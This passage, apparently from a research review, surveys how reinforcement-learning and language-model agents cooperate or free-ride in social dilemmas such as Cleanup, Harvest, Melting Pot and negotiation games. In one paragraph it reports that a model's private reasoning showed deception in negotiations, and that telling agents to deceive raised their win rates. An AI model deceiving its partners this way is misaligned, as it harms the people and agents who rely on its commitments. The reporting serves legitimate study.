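A preference for a ratio can encourage an agent to waste reward. Suppose an agent earns 10, the others average 5 and the target is 45 degrees. The gap is 0.32 radians, so with w = 20 the agent's utility is about 3.6. If it threw away half its reward, its utility would rise to 5, although nobody else would gain. With w = 10, keeping everything gives it a utility of 6.8, which is better than the 5 it would get by throwing half away. The designer therefore has to choose w carefully.

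McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of agents with different orientations in two mixed-motive Markov games. Their results suggest that agents from mixed populations learn more general and more successful policies than agents from uniform ones, plausibly because they meet a wider range of behaviour in training. A mixture is therefore useful even if the designer has no view about which orientation is best.

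### Coupling an agent to its partner's hunger

An agent can also have a stake in another's bodily condition instead of its score. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave simulated agents an energy level to maintain. An agent's drive D measures how far its energy is from the ideal level, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant. The coupling adds half of the partner's drive:

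D = D_own + 0.5·D_partner.

One of the test worlds in Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) is a row of five cells, with the partner trapped at the left end and food at the right. The active agent can eat the food or carry it to the partner. In a later version, the active agent also had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, a list of five numbers. It learned the link between energy and expression from its own body and applied it to the partner.

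Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and gains 0.1 from a meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1 or rises above 1. A partner that starts at zero and never eats lasts about 333 steps. Each agent needs a meal about every 33 steps to keep its energy steady, and a delivery takes about ten steps including the walk back, so the active agent can easily feed both.

| What the active agent has | Average steps survived, over 20 runs |
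|---|---|
| An estimate of the partner's energy, without coupling | 342 |
| Coupling, without a direct observation of the partner's energy | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,812 |

The first figure is close to the survival time of a partner that gets no food. Knowing about the partner's hunger made no difference unless that hunger also affected the agent's reward. With this coupling alone, the agent fed its partner regardless of how hungry it was. In the earliest and simplest test world, agents with both coupling and observation passed food more often when the partner was low on energy. On the grid, the advantage of adding observation is less certain, since the 95 percent intervals around the last two figures are ±558 and ±368.

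For the main result, it is fair to object that the designers put the helpfulness into the reward and then found it in the behaviour. Yoshida and Man show analytically that, in the simplest world, an uncoupled agent never gains by passing food. Their experiments also show that agents can learn to pass food, and can do so from a partner's expression without direct access to its energy level.

The grid experiment is also not a social dilemma between two active agents, because the trapped partner has no choices to make. Yoshida and Man therefore tried an open field where both agents could move, but either could be immobilised by accident and need rescue. Again, the agents helped each other only with coupling. But both agents had the coupling, so the test does not show how a coupled agent would fare with a selfish one.

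### Paying other agents

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) leave the agents' preferences unchanged and let them send each other rewards. In their method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has an ordinary policy and a second neural network that sets the reward it sends to each of the others, based on their actions. Each agent learns from its reward from the environment plus everything the others send it.

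The payment network learns in two stages. The other agents first update their policies using the payments they received. Then all agents play again, and agent i adjusts its payments to increase its own reward from the environment in this second round, minus a cost for what it paid in the first. If ηᵢ stands for the settings of agent i's payment network, θⱼ for agent j's updated policy and Jᵢ for agent i's return from the environment, the adjustment before costs is

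Σ (∂θⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ · ∂Jᵢ/∂θⱼ, summed over the other agents j.

The first factor measures how a change in payments affects what agent j learns. The second measures how the resulting change in agent j's policy affects agent i's return.

A simpler design would give agents an extra "pay" action and let them learn its value as they would for any other action. Yang and colleagues tried this and found that results varied widely between runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what follows in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many rounds of learning.

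A small game called Escape Room illustrates the method. An agent that leaves through a door earns 10 points, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, which costs 1 point. Two agents can therefore earn at most 9 points between them. LIO agents came close to this in 20 runs, whereas ordinary learners ended with negative totals because they stayed where they were or both went to the door.

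On two small Cleanup maps, pairs of LIO agents also collected more apples than ordinary or inequity-averse learners, and nearly as many as a single learner that controlled both agents. One agent cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner for work that would otherwise have gone unrewarded.

### How payments lead to exploitation

The apple counts do not include the rewards that agents give each other. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a master's thesis, subtracted these rewards from the giver's total. In Cleanup, the LIO agent that cleaned ended with +100 and the one that rewarded it ended with −60, while two ordinary learners earned +5 each. The LIO pair earned 40 points in total instead of 10, but the giver did 65 points worse than an ordinary learner. When it tried to give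 less, the cleaner stopped working.

In a modified Escape Room, the recipient was the loser. Chelărescu reduced the reward for leaving from 10 to 1.1, so that ordinary learners stayed where they were and earned 0. One LIO agent paid the other to pull the lever and stopped paying once the other had learned to do it. The recipient kept pulling anyway. The thesis defines exploitation as the amount by which an agent does worse than an independent learner, counting any payments it receives:

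exploitation = max(0, return as an independent learner − return with payments).

In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The ordinary learner came to cooperate, while the LIO agent defected.

A natural remedy is to let agents refuse rewards from other agents, because an agent does not learn from a reward it refuses. Chelărescu added an action that does this. It stopped the exploitation in the modified Escape Room, but it also ended the cooperation, and both agents stayed at the start.

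That game is an especially hard test because the lever costs 1 point and the door gives 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 leaves both agents better off. In the original game, any payment between 1 and 10 would do. The thesis also doesn't state how many runs its results come from. The experiments show that payments can lead to exploitation, but they are weaker evidence that a right to refuse must destroy cooperation. Chelărescu suggests making the recipient plan ahead as the payer does, by learning how accepting a payment will change its own future behaviour.

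### Taking account of what others learn

Payments are one form of opponent shaping, in which one agent influences how another learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes two families of methods. In the first, an agent includes the other's next learning step in its own update. In the second, an agent learns from experience, over many episodes, how its behaviour changes the other agent.

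Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, belongs to the first family. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return when the two agents have policies θ₁ and θ₂. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase this value and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α·∂V₂/∂θ₂

is the step that agent 2 will take to increase its own return, and α is the size of that step. This adds to agent 1's update the term

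(∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁)ᵀ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The term has the same structure as LIO's formula, with ordinary actions taking the place of payments.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can lead to cooperation. Suppose R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. Agent 2 cooperates with probability p in each round. Agent 1 cooperates with a fraction c of the time overall, and its probability of cooperating is higher by d after agent 2 has cooperated than after it has defected. Agent 2's average reward is then 1 + 4c − p − pc. If it cooperates slightly more often, its reward changes at the rate

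−1 − c + (4 − p)·d.

If agent 1 never reciprocates, d is 0 and the rate is always negative, so agent 2 learns to defect. If both agents currently cooperate half the time, the rate becomes positive once d exceeds about 0.43. Agent 2 then learns to cooperate, which benefits agent 1. An ordinary learner in agent 1's position would miss this reason to reciprocate, because it treats p as fixed.

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, and it requires access to the other agent's policy, rewards and learning rule. Later methods relax these requirements. M-FOS (2022) treats a series of episodes as one larger game, in which an outer learner chooses the policy that an inner agent uses next. SHAPER (2024) combines the outer learner and inner agent in a single network with memory, which acts on its history of play.

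Advantage Alignment, from 2025, builds reciprocity into the learning rule. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula. An action's advantage A is how much better it is than the policy's average, and agent i replaces its own advantage at time t with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ·Σⱼ [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ·Aᵢ(k), summed over earlier steps k]·Aⱼ(t),

where β sets the strength of the shaping and j runs over the other agents. The part in square brackets is positive if the interaction has recently gone well for agent i. In that case, the formula strengthens actions that benefit the others. If the interaction has gone badly, it weakens those actions. For example, suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for agent i and +1 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the bracket equals 2, the adjusted advantage is +0.5 and the helpful action becomes more likely. If the bracket equals −2,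 the adjusted advantage is −1.5.

The 2026 paper describes the method as suitable for more than two agents and for agents that see only part of the world, which would make it a good candidate for worlds like Cleanup. But *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded the method from a comparison of shaping methods because it failed its reproduction tests.

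### A learning rule found by training

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network, DUOS, rather than designing a shaping formula. They trained it to produce policy updates that give an agent the highest reward over a long series of matches. It trained against copies of itself, ordinary learners, and simple players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. After training, DUOS needs only its own rewards and the actions it has observed, not the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule.

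In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner each cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the ordinary learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. If their choices were independent, these rates would give DUOS about 4.4 points per round and its partner about 0.6, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation. Lee and colleagues then replayed each series with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, and the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The ordinary learner's high cooperation in the original series therefore depended on how DUOS's policy changed over the matches.

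When two copies of DUOS played each other, both cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds. Copies from separate training runs learned to cooperate in a similar way. But when DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two copies' rewards. This full reward sharing may account for much of the cooperation, so the results are weak evidence that self-interested shapers exploit naive agents but cooperate with equals.

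DUOS showed no shaping in its grid-world test, the Coin Game. In the usual form of this game, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains one point while the other loses two. DUOS averaged 0.048 points per step and came third of five methods, behind SHAPER and M-FOS. Shaping does not explain this rank, because the rule DUOS learned had become almost identical to an ordinary learning rule. Lee and colleagues suspect that the form of the rule was too restrictive, since in this game it could only scale the size of an ordinary update. They have not yet tested DUOS in Harvest or Cleanup.

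The most serious objection to shaping as a route to cooperation is that it serves the shaper, producing cooperation when the shaper benefits from cooperating and exploitation when the other agent is easy to exploit. Training against tougher opponents offers some protection. Practising against agents trained to exploit it reduced DUOS's exploitability in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, from 0.376 to 0.144. This training does not stop DUOS from exploiting others.

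### When each agent has its own owner

In most of these experiments, one team chose the rewards and learning rules of every agent. If each agent had a separate owner, each owner would decide whether to adopt a mechanism for cooperation, and might prefer that only the others adopt it.

In the simplified Cleanup orchard described earlier, an agent whose four neighbours all clean collects more apples if it only eats. An owner who wants apples would therefore leave guilt out of their agent and let the others clean, so the owners now face the social dilemma that their agents faced. Reward sharing and coupling to a partner's needs have the same weakness when only one owner adopts them, because a selfish partner can accept the help and give nothing back.

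Envy is more robust in one respect, since a single envious agent made the harvest sustainable for a group of five. But its owner bears the loss from every fine it imposes, while all the owners benefit from the larger stock, so each would prefer that someone else supplied the envious agent. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether inequity aversion would emerge if agents' preferences evolved. Testing this would help show whether it can survive among competitors.

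Separate owners may also hide or falsify information. This matters for inequity-averse agents, which need to see each other's rewards. In the later experiment by Yoshida and Man, both agents expressed hunger through the same fixed mapping, so neither could fake it. But an owner could build an agent that always looked hungry, and a coupled partner would keep feeding it.

Owners could overcome some of these problems by agreeing to a binding contract to share what their agents earn, instead of relying on each agent's preference for sharing. If they could check the earnings and enforce the contract, no owner would gain by secretly giving its agent selfish preferences.

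Payments suit agents with separate owners better than changed preferences do, because a selfish owner has a reason to pay for useful work and to accept payment for it. But LIO sends rewards directly into the recipient's learning process, which an owner can refuse to allow. Yang and colleagues' version of LIO for separate agents estimates the other agents' policies from their actions, but it still needs to know or estimate what those agents observe and earn. Paying in something the owners value, such as money, would avoid the need for access to the recipient's learning process. The recipient would also need protection, such as a contract or continued learning, against a payer that stops paying once the work has become a habit.

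Opponent shaping needs the least consent from other agents' owners. DUOS can shape an ordinary learner without access to its policy or rewards, and the owner of a DUOS agent has a selfish reason to use it. Shaping would therefore still work when agents have different owners, but the resulting cooperation might not last. Because shaping works by changing what the other agent learns, that agent's owner would have reason to switch to a shaper or stop the agent from learning.

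If all owners chose DUOS, their agents might cooperate, as copies of DUOS do with each other. Agents that use different shaping methods can do much worse together. In Lee and colleagues' tournament of Chicken, SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against ordinary learners, drove straight ahead. DUOS did not yield to them, and most of their encounters with it ended in crashes that earned both sides nothing.

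## Behaviour with unfamiliar partners

Agents usually train alongside copies of themselves or a fixed set of companions, but once in use they may meet systems that other companies built. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, or how rival manufacturers' cars will drive.

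An agent's companions are part of the environment in which it learned, so good results from joint training are weak evidence of how it will perform with unfamiliar partners. In a group that shares all its rewards, for example, no agent gains by robbing another, so the agents get little practice at guarding food from thieves. The trained cooks in Overcooked scored lower with strangers even though all the cooks had the same goal. When interests partly conflict, a stranger may also exploit the agent or try to cooperate on different terms.

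### How Melting Pot tests agents

Melting Pot is a collection of grid worlds and tests that measures how agents behave with unfamiliar agents. Its first version has 21 worlds, for two to sixteen players, and about 85 tests. Each world, or "substrate", consists of a map, objects and rules. The agents under test are called focal agents, and the unfamiliar agents they meet are called background agents. Each test, or "scenario", combines a world with a background population and sets the number of focal and background agents.

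The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer trains a group of agents in a world, using any method and unlimited practice, but without access to the background agents.
2. Training stops. The agents can still react to what they see, but their policies no longer change.
3. The tester fills each focal place with an agent drawn at random from the trained group. The same agent can come up twice, so the developer cannot count on getting one cleaner and one eater.
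4. Background agents take the remaining places, and the tester runs the episodes.
5. The focal agents' average return is the score. The background agents' returns do not count towards it.

Leibo and colleagues trained many of the background agents with special rewards that produce a chosen behaviour. For example, one such agent in Cleanup cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few outsiders present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and often have to recognise and follow the conventions of the agents around them. Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal agents and outsiders. A universalization test uses only copies of one focal agent to show what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

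### Which agents coped with strangers

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that shared rewards among all the agents during training. Each agent trained for a billion steps. On average, the selfish versions did better in the tests. The table gives average returns for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall results.

| World and partners | Selfish | Reward-sharing |
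|---|---|---|
| Open orchard, training partners only | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Open orchard, 2 of 16 are greedy strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Open orchard, 6 of 16 are greedy strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Walled orchard, training partners only | 99.4 | 26.1 |
| Walled orchard, 12 of 16 are strangers | 81.2 | 4.7 |
| Cleanup, training partners only | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Cleanup, 3 of 7 are free-riding strangers | 0.0 | 28.4 |
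| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners only | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 7 of 8 are cooperating strangers | 21.3 | 6.0 |

In the open orchard, reward-sharing agents collected four times as many apples as selfish ones when they were among themselves. Two greedy outsiders removed most of that lead, and six reversed it. The selfish agents' scores barely changed, but only because they were already low. Agents that acted at random averaged 30.0 in the same orchard, nearly twice as much as the selfish agents.

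The selfish agents' success in the walled orchard is better evidence of generalisation. A single agent can keep a room of apples for itself there by defending the door, as in Perolat and colleagues' walled orchards. This works against strangers as well as companions, so the selfish agents kept most of their return even when strangers outnumbered them three to one.

In Cleanup, only agents trained with reward-sharing methods learned to do significantly better than chance. Their cooperation was fragile, although some of the loss with three free-riders was unavoidable. They also did badly in the universalization test, where groups of copies of one reward-sharing agent averaged 13.5, compared with 188.6 for the original group. This suggests that the agents had specialised and relied on particular companions to do the rest of the work.

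Leibo and colleagues attribute the prosocial agents' losses in some worlds to defectors, who exploit agents that have learned only to cooperate. This explanation fits the open orchard but not the last row of the table, where the strangers nearly always cooperate. In that world, agents collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, and when one fires a beam at another, both receive payoffs based on what they hold. If they tie, the agent that was hit is out of play for 200 steps by default. Two cooperators tie, so a visitor that fires more slowly than the strangers could spend much of the episode out of play. Repeating the test without this rule would show how much of the loss it causes.

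The same row shows that an agent can score highly in Melting Pot without cooperating. The selfish visitor earned 21.3 in a scenario where, according to its designers, the rational objective is to exploit the cooperators. The team also measured the background agents' returns, which were higher on average alongside reward-sharing agents than alongside selfish ones. Agapiou and colleagues later extended the collection in *Melting Pot 2.0*, and researchers have since placed language models in its worlds.

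### Fair outcomes that do not fit together

Two agents can also fail to cooperate even when neither wants to exploit the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies "bargaining problems", which are games with several stable outcomes that the players rank differently, none of which can be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The agents may bargain implicitly, only by sticking to the plans they prefer.

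Suppose companies A and B each own a robot in a shared warehouse, and the robots must lift crates together. An eastern crate earns A 4 points and B 1 point, and a western crate earns them 2 points each. If the robots go to different crates, both companies earn nothing. Stastny and colleagues used a game with these payoffs.

| Plan | A earns | B earns | Total | Lower of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
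| Always east | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always west | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each plan is best by a different reasonable standard of fairness. Going east gives the highest total earnings, going west gives the most to the worse-off company, and alternating gives the highest product of the two companies' earnings, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. If A trains its robot to maximize the total and B trains its robot to maximize the worse-off company's earnings, A's robot always goes east and B's always goes west. Both companies then earn 0, although any of the three plans would have given each at least 1.

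Neither robot gains from the mismatch, so greed does not explain this failure. If the companies swapped principles, A's robot would go west for B's sake and B's robot would go east for A's, and they would still get nothing. The problem is also harder than choosing between clockwise and anticlockwise in a circular kitchen, where the cooks' owners do not care which direction the cooks take. If the crates were worth 3 to A and 2 to B in the east, and 2 to A and 3 to B in the west, a coin toss that both robots could see would give a fair answer by any impartial standard. The actual payoffs are not symmetric in this way, so different impartial standards give different answers.

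Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, tested two methods known to produce cooperation in social dilemmas. They used a version of the warehouse game without a grid, in which agents repeatedly choose between two actions. One method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare, and switches to a punishing policy when the partner departs from it. Agents were paired with partners from separate training runs. When both agents maximised their total payoff, one earned 3.87 per round and the other 0.97. When both used a welfare measure that penalised inequality, each earned 2.00. When the two agents used different measures, both earned 0.00.

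The other method was LOLA, the form of opponent shaping described earlier, which has no explicit standard of fairness. Pairs that had trained together earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average, mostly by settling on one of the three plans in the table. Agents from separate runs earned 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much, because they had often settled on different plans. Agents from two companies could therefore fail to cooperate even if both companies used identical training software.

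### The price of flexibility

One remedy is to make agents willing to follow more than one standard. Stastny and colleagues tried a protocol in which each agent announces the standards it accepts, and the pair follows one chosen at random from those they share. Two agents that accept both the total and equality as standards earn 3 and 1.5 on average, and a flexible agent never ends up with nothing.

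But flexibility gives the other side a reason to insist. If B's robot accepts both standards, A can announce only the total and earn 4 instead of 3. If B's robot insists on equality, A earns 0 by insisting instead of 2. A therefore does better by insisting if it believes that B will be flexible more than two thirds of the time, and the same threshold holds for B. If both companies are that confident, both will insist and end up worse off than if both had been flexible.

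The later paper by Stastny and colleagues develops this idea into "norm-adaptive" policies, which follow different norms in different circumstances. One of the paper's test games is a grid world with two players and two kinds of coin. The players can take a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the same colour can take the other kind. Always sharing the cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, while a more equal arrangement lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin alone without retaliation. Norm-adaptive policies significantly increased cooperation in the experiments, but the trade-off between cooperation and exploitability remained. The tit-for-tat methods also require each agent to know the other's rewards, which a rival company would have reason to hide.

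The companies could instead agree on a standard before training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses raising developers' awareness of the problem and helping them reach such agreements. One shared standard is enough in the warehouse, but Stastny and colleagues expect full coordination to become impractical as systems grow more complex. They suggest looking for agreements that achieve most of the benefit with little communication.

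### Strangers who can talk

Language gives agents a way to negotiate before they act. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied Melting Pot's method to agents that interact only through text. Each agent describes what it wants to say or do, and a component called the Game Master determines what happens and what the agents observe.

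The organisers ran a contest with five settings, in which friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the program around it, which could add memory or calculations. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones, in both resident and visitor mode.

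The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result in each scenario) to 1 (the best). Only five entries did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

The top five entries and the baseline then played each other. The entry that had ranked fourth won, and the previous leader came last, falling from 111 rating points above the baseline in the first round to 26 below it. The leader's fall is stronger evidence that partners matter than the winner's rise. The leader came first or second in the first round under all five ranking rules, so its fall is hard to attribute to an unstable ranking. The winner's first-round place ranged from second to thirteenth depending on the rule.

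The contest scores are limited evidence about language models. Gemma 2 was small even by 2024 standards and sometimes produced meaningless output. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to those scenarios. Every submitted agent also ran on the same model, so even unfamiliar partners in the final had much in common. Agents from separate developers could differ more, but the contest did not test them.

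### Cooperation depends on the partners

One of the background agents in Melting Pot's Cleanup cleans the river only if at least two others are already cleaning. It joins in when grouped with two steady cleaners, but in a group of seven agents that all follow this rule, nobody starts and the river stays dirty. The agent's policy is the same in both groups, but a tester who saw only one of them would call it a cooperator or a free-rider, depending on which partners it had.

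How an agent's concern for others affects its behaviour depends partly on the situations it met in training. The reward-sharing agents learned from an objective that counted everyone's return, but only in those situations, and they did not learn how to protect an orchard from thieves. Cooperation can also fail when both agents mean well, as with the two robots that give way to each other.

A single average over many partners hides how much an agent's results depend on its partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma world, the reward-sharing agent earns more among its training partners, and the selfish one earns more among strangers who cooperate. If these were the only two situations, the reward-sharing agent would average more only if it spent over about 58 percent of its episodes with its training partners. The tester's choice of partners therefore determines which agent looks better, and separate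 results for each kind of partner would be more informative.

An agent can also be more cooperative than others in one respect and less in another. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, had six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI play a conquest game in which they could make non-binding deals in private. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 percent of its agreements, compared with 70.2 percent for the six models overall, but its private reasoning showed deception in 31.2 percent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 percent overall. Instructions can change such behaviour without further training. When the team told agents to deceive where necessary, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2 to 32.7 percent, so an owner who cares only about winning has a reason to give that instruction.

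## Language models as the agents

The learners in Harvest had to strip their orchard many times before they could discover that a bare patch stays bare. A language model can read that rule in its instructions and work out the consequences before its first move. It has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which covers overfishing, public goods experiments and disputes over cleaning duties, and probably includes papers on Harvest and Cleanup.

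This knowledge changes the likely causes of a failure. A newly trained network that strips an orchard may not have learned how apples regrow. A language model that does so when its prompt states the rule may instead be following an instruction to maximise its own score, expecting the others to be greedy, or unable to carry out a sensible plan. It may also be continuing the kind of story that the prompt seems to begin.

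### Rivers and orchards with hidden rules

Guo and colleagues designed OpenSocialJax, a pair of worlds based on Cleanup and Harvest, so that models could not rely on a remembered solution. In the first, OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents pick up tools at four kinds of station, and an agent's last two pick-ups, in order, form one of 16 combinations. Five combinations each clear light waste of one colour, one turns dark waste medium, and one turns medium waste light. The other nine do nothing. Clearing a dark cell therefore takes three combinations, which one agent can make in turn or several agents can divide between them. There are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to the 16 combinations.

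In the second world, OpenHarvest, apples have five possible colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. For each colour, hidden rules set how much reward an apple gives at each stage and how fast its cell regrows if an agent eats it at that stage. The stage with the highest reward need not be the one with the fastest regrowth. There are 6¹⁰ possible rule sets, or about 60 million.

The prompts leave out these details but explain the dilemma. In OpenCleanup, they explain that cleaning helps everyone and that apples go to whoever reaches them first. In OpenHarvest, they explain that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. The OpenCleanup prompt also calls the world "Clean Up", so a model may recognise the game, which limits what its behaviour shows about other settings.

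The experiments used eight models from 2026: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The map and the hidden rules stayed the same through the five trials of an episode. From one trial to the next, each agent kept a record of the rules it had found and a short list of lessons it had written for itself.

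Most of the improvement in OpenCleanup came after the first trial. Most teams cleared their first waste cell after 60 to 70 steps in the first trial and within 10 to 25 steps in later ones. Claude Opus 5.5 teams ate their first apple at step 157 in the first trial and at about step 47 afterwards. Qwen3.5-4B was far slower, partly because its agents kept losing working tools by picking up another tool. More than half of the working tools they made were replacements for ones they had just lost.

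### Learning to leave the cleaning to others

To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues computed the effective number of cleaners,

N_eff = 1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the waste the team cleared. If five agents each do a fifth of the work, the result is 5. If one does 60 percent and another does 40 percent, it is 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9. This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, whose agents were still learning to make the tools.

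A falling number could also reflect a sensible division of labour, so the researchers also counted the total waste cleared. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams kept cleaning at a high rate and their returns held or rose, which suggests specialisation. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash teams cleaned less and earned less in the last trial than in the second, which suggests free-riding.

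The agents' notes show how the change came about. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6 Luna agent recorded that it had eaten 39 apples without firing its beam or entering the river. A teammate recorded that in the same trial it had cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and eaten nothing. Each agent sees only its own score, so the first had good reason to keep eating apples and the second to stop clearing cells.

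Some agents clearly noticed how much the cleaning contributed to their own harvest, although Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook this. In one note, an agent counted 25 river cells that others had cleared and concluded that it could rely on them. This meets the definition of free-riding more clearly than any score could show. Notes are still imperfect evidence of what an agent will do. For example, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent wrote a plan to clear a stretch of river in the third trial and then cleared no waste.

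### Every orchard ran out

Piatti and colleagues built GovSim in 2024, and according to Guo and colleagues, its societies of language-model agents often depleted the resource they shared. The models of 2026 also failed to sustain a shared resource in OpenHarvest, where every team ate its last apple before the trial ended, after which nothing could regrow. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchards alive much longer than the others. The remaining teams earned returns fairly close to those of a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can.

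The table gives averages for five of the eight models. The last column is the return divided by the points per apple, which is approximately the number of apples each agent ate per trial.

| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple | Return per agent | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 | 16.1 |
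| GPT-6 Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76% | 37% | 0.62 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 0.61 | 8.3 | 13.6 |

Claude agents earned about 52 percent more than GPT-6 Luna agents but ate only about 19 percent more apples. Their orchards lasted longer, which explains part of the gap, but the larger part came from eating each apple at the right moment. Knowledge of the hidden payoffs does not explain Claude's lead, since GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents knew just as much. Timing and restraint overlap, because an agent that waits for an apple to ripen also leaves it hanging, where it helps neighbouring apples regrow. Still, because returns also depend on timing, a high return in OpenHarvest is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

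What restraint the Claude agents showed wore off over the trials. After the first trial, one agent noted that it and a teammate had eaten a patch bare by step 64, and it resolved never to take the last three apples. Orchards lasted longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others stripped the patches anyway. The others were copies of the same model, but the prompt did not state this. Each agent grew greedier in response to its teammates, which gave them more reason to do the same.

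In the terms used for social dilemmas, this is fear as much as greed. Guo and colleagues checked the incentives using only GPT-6 Luna, telling some agents to care about the whole group and others only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more whatever the others did, so both fear and greed were present. In OpenCleanup, there was greed without fear, because a lone cleaner among selfish agents still earned more than an agent in a group where nobody had been told to help. An easy follow-up would be to tell the agents that all five run on the same model. An agent that knew this could reason that its teammates would probably reach the same conclusion it did, which would weaken the case for eating first.

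### One Claude among four other models

Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams of five models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude cooperated in one world but stopped cooperating in the other.

In OpenCleanup's mixed team, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning over the trials, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. Claude wrote in its notes that one teammate never cleaned, but it continued to clean. The mixed team gathered more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. Claude's return was far lower than in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

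In OpenHarvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker models did on their own. Claude's agents soon noted that other agents took most of the apples they spared, and they stopped sparing them. They still chose the stage with the highest reward where they could, but their returns fell to the other models' level.

Much of the difference arises because, as in the original Cleanup and Harvest, a few agents can keep a river clean for everyone but cannot save an orchard if others overharvest. Claude's lower return in OpenCleanup does not prove that it made a sacrifice, because the river might have clogged without its cleaning and Claude might have earned even less. Settling this would require replacing Claude's cleaning with harvesting, keeping the other four agents, and comparing Claude's returns. All these results come from three episodes per world, and the models ran with different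 amounts of reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran with reasoning switched off because its chains of thought were otherwise too long.

### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

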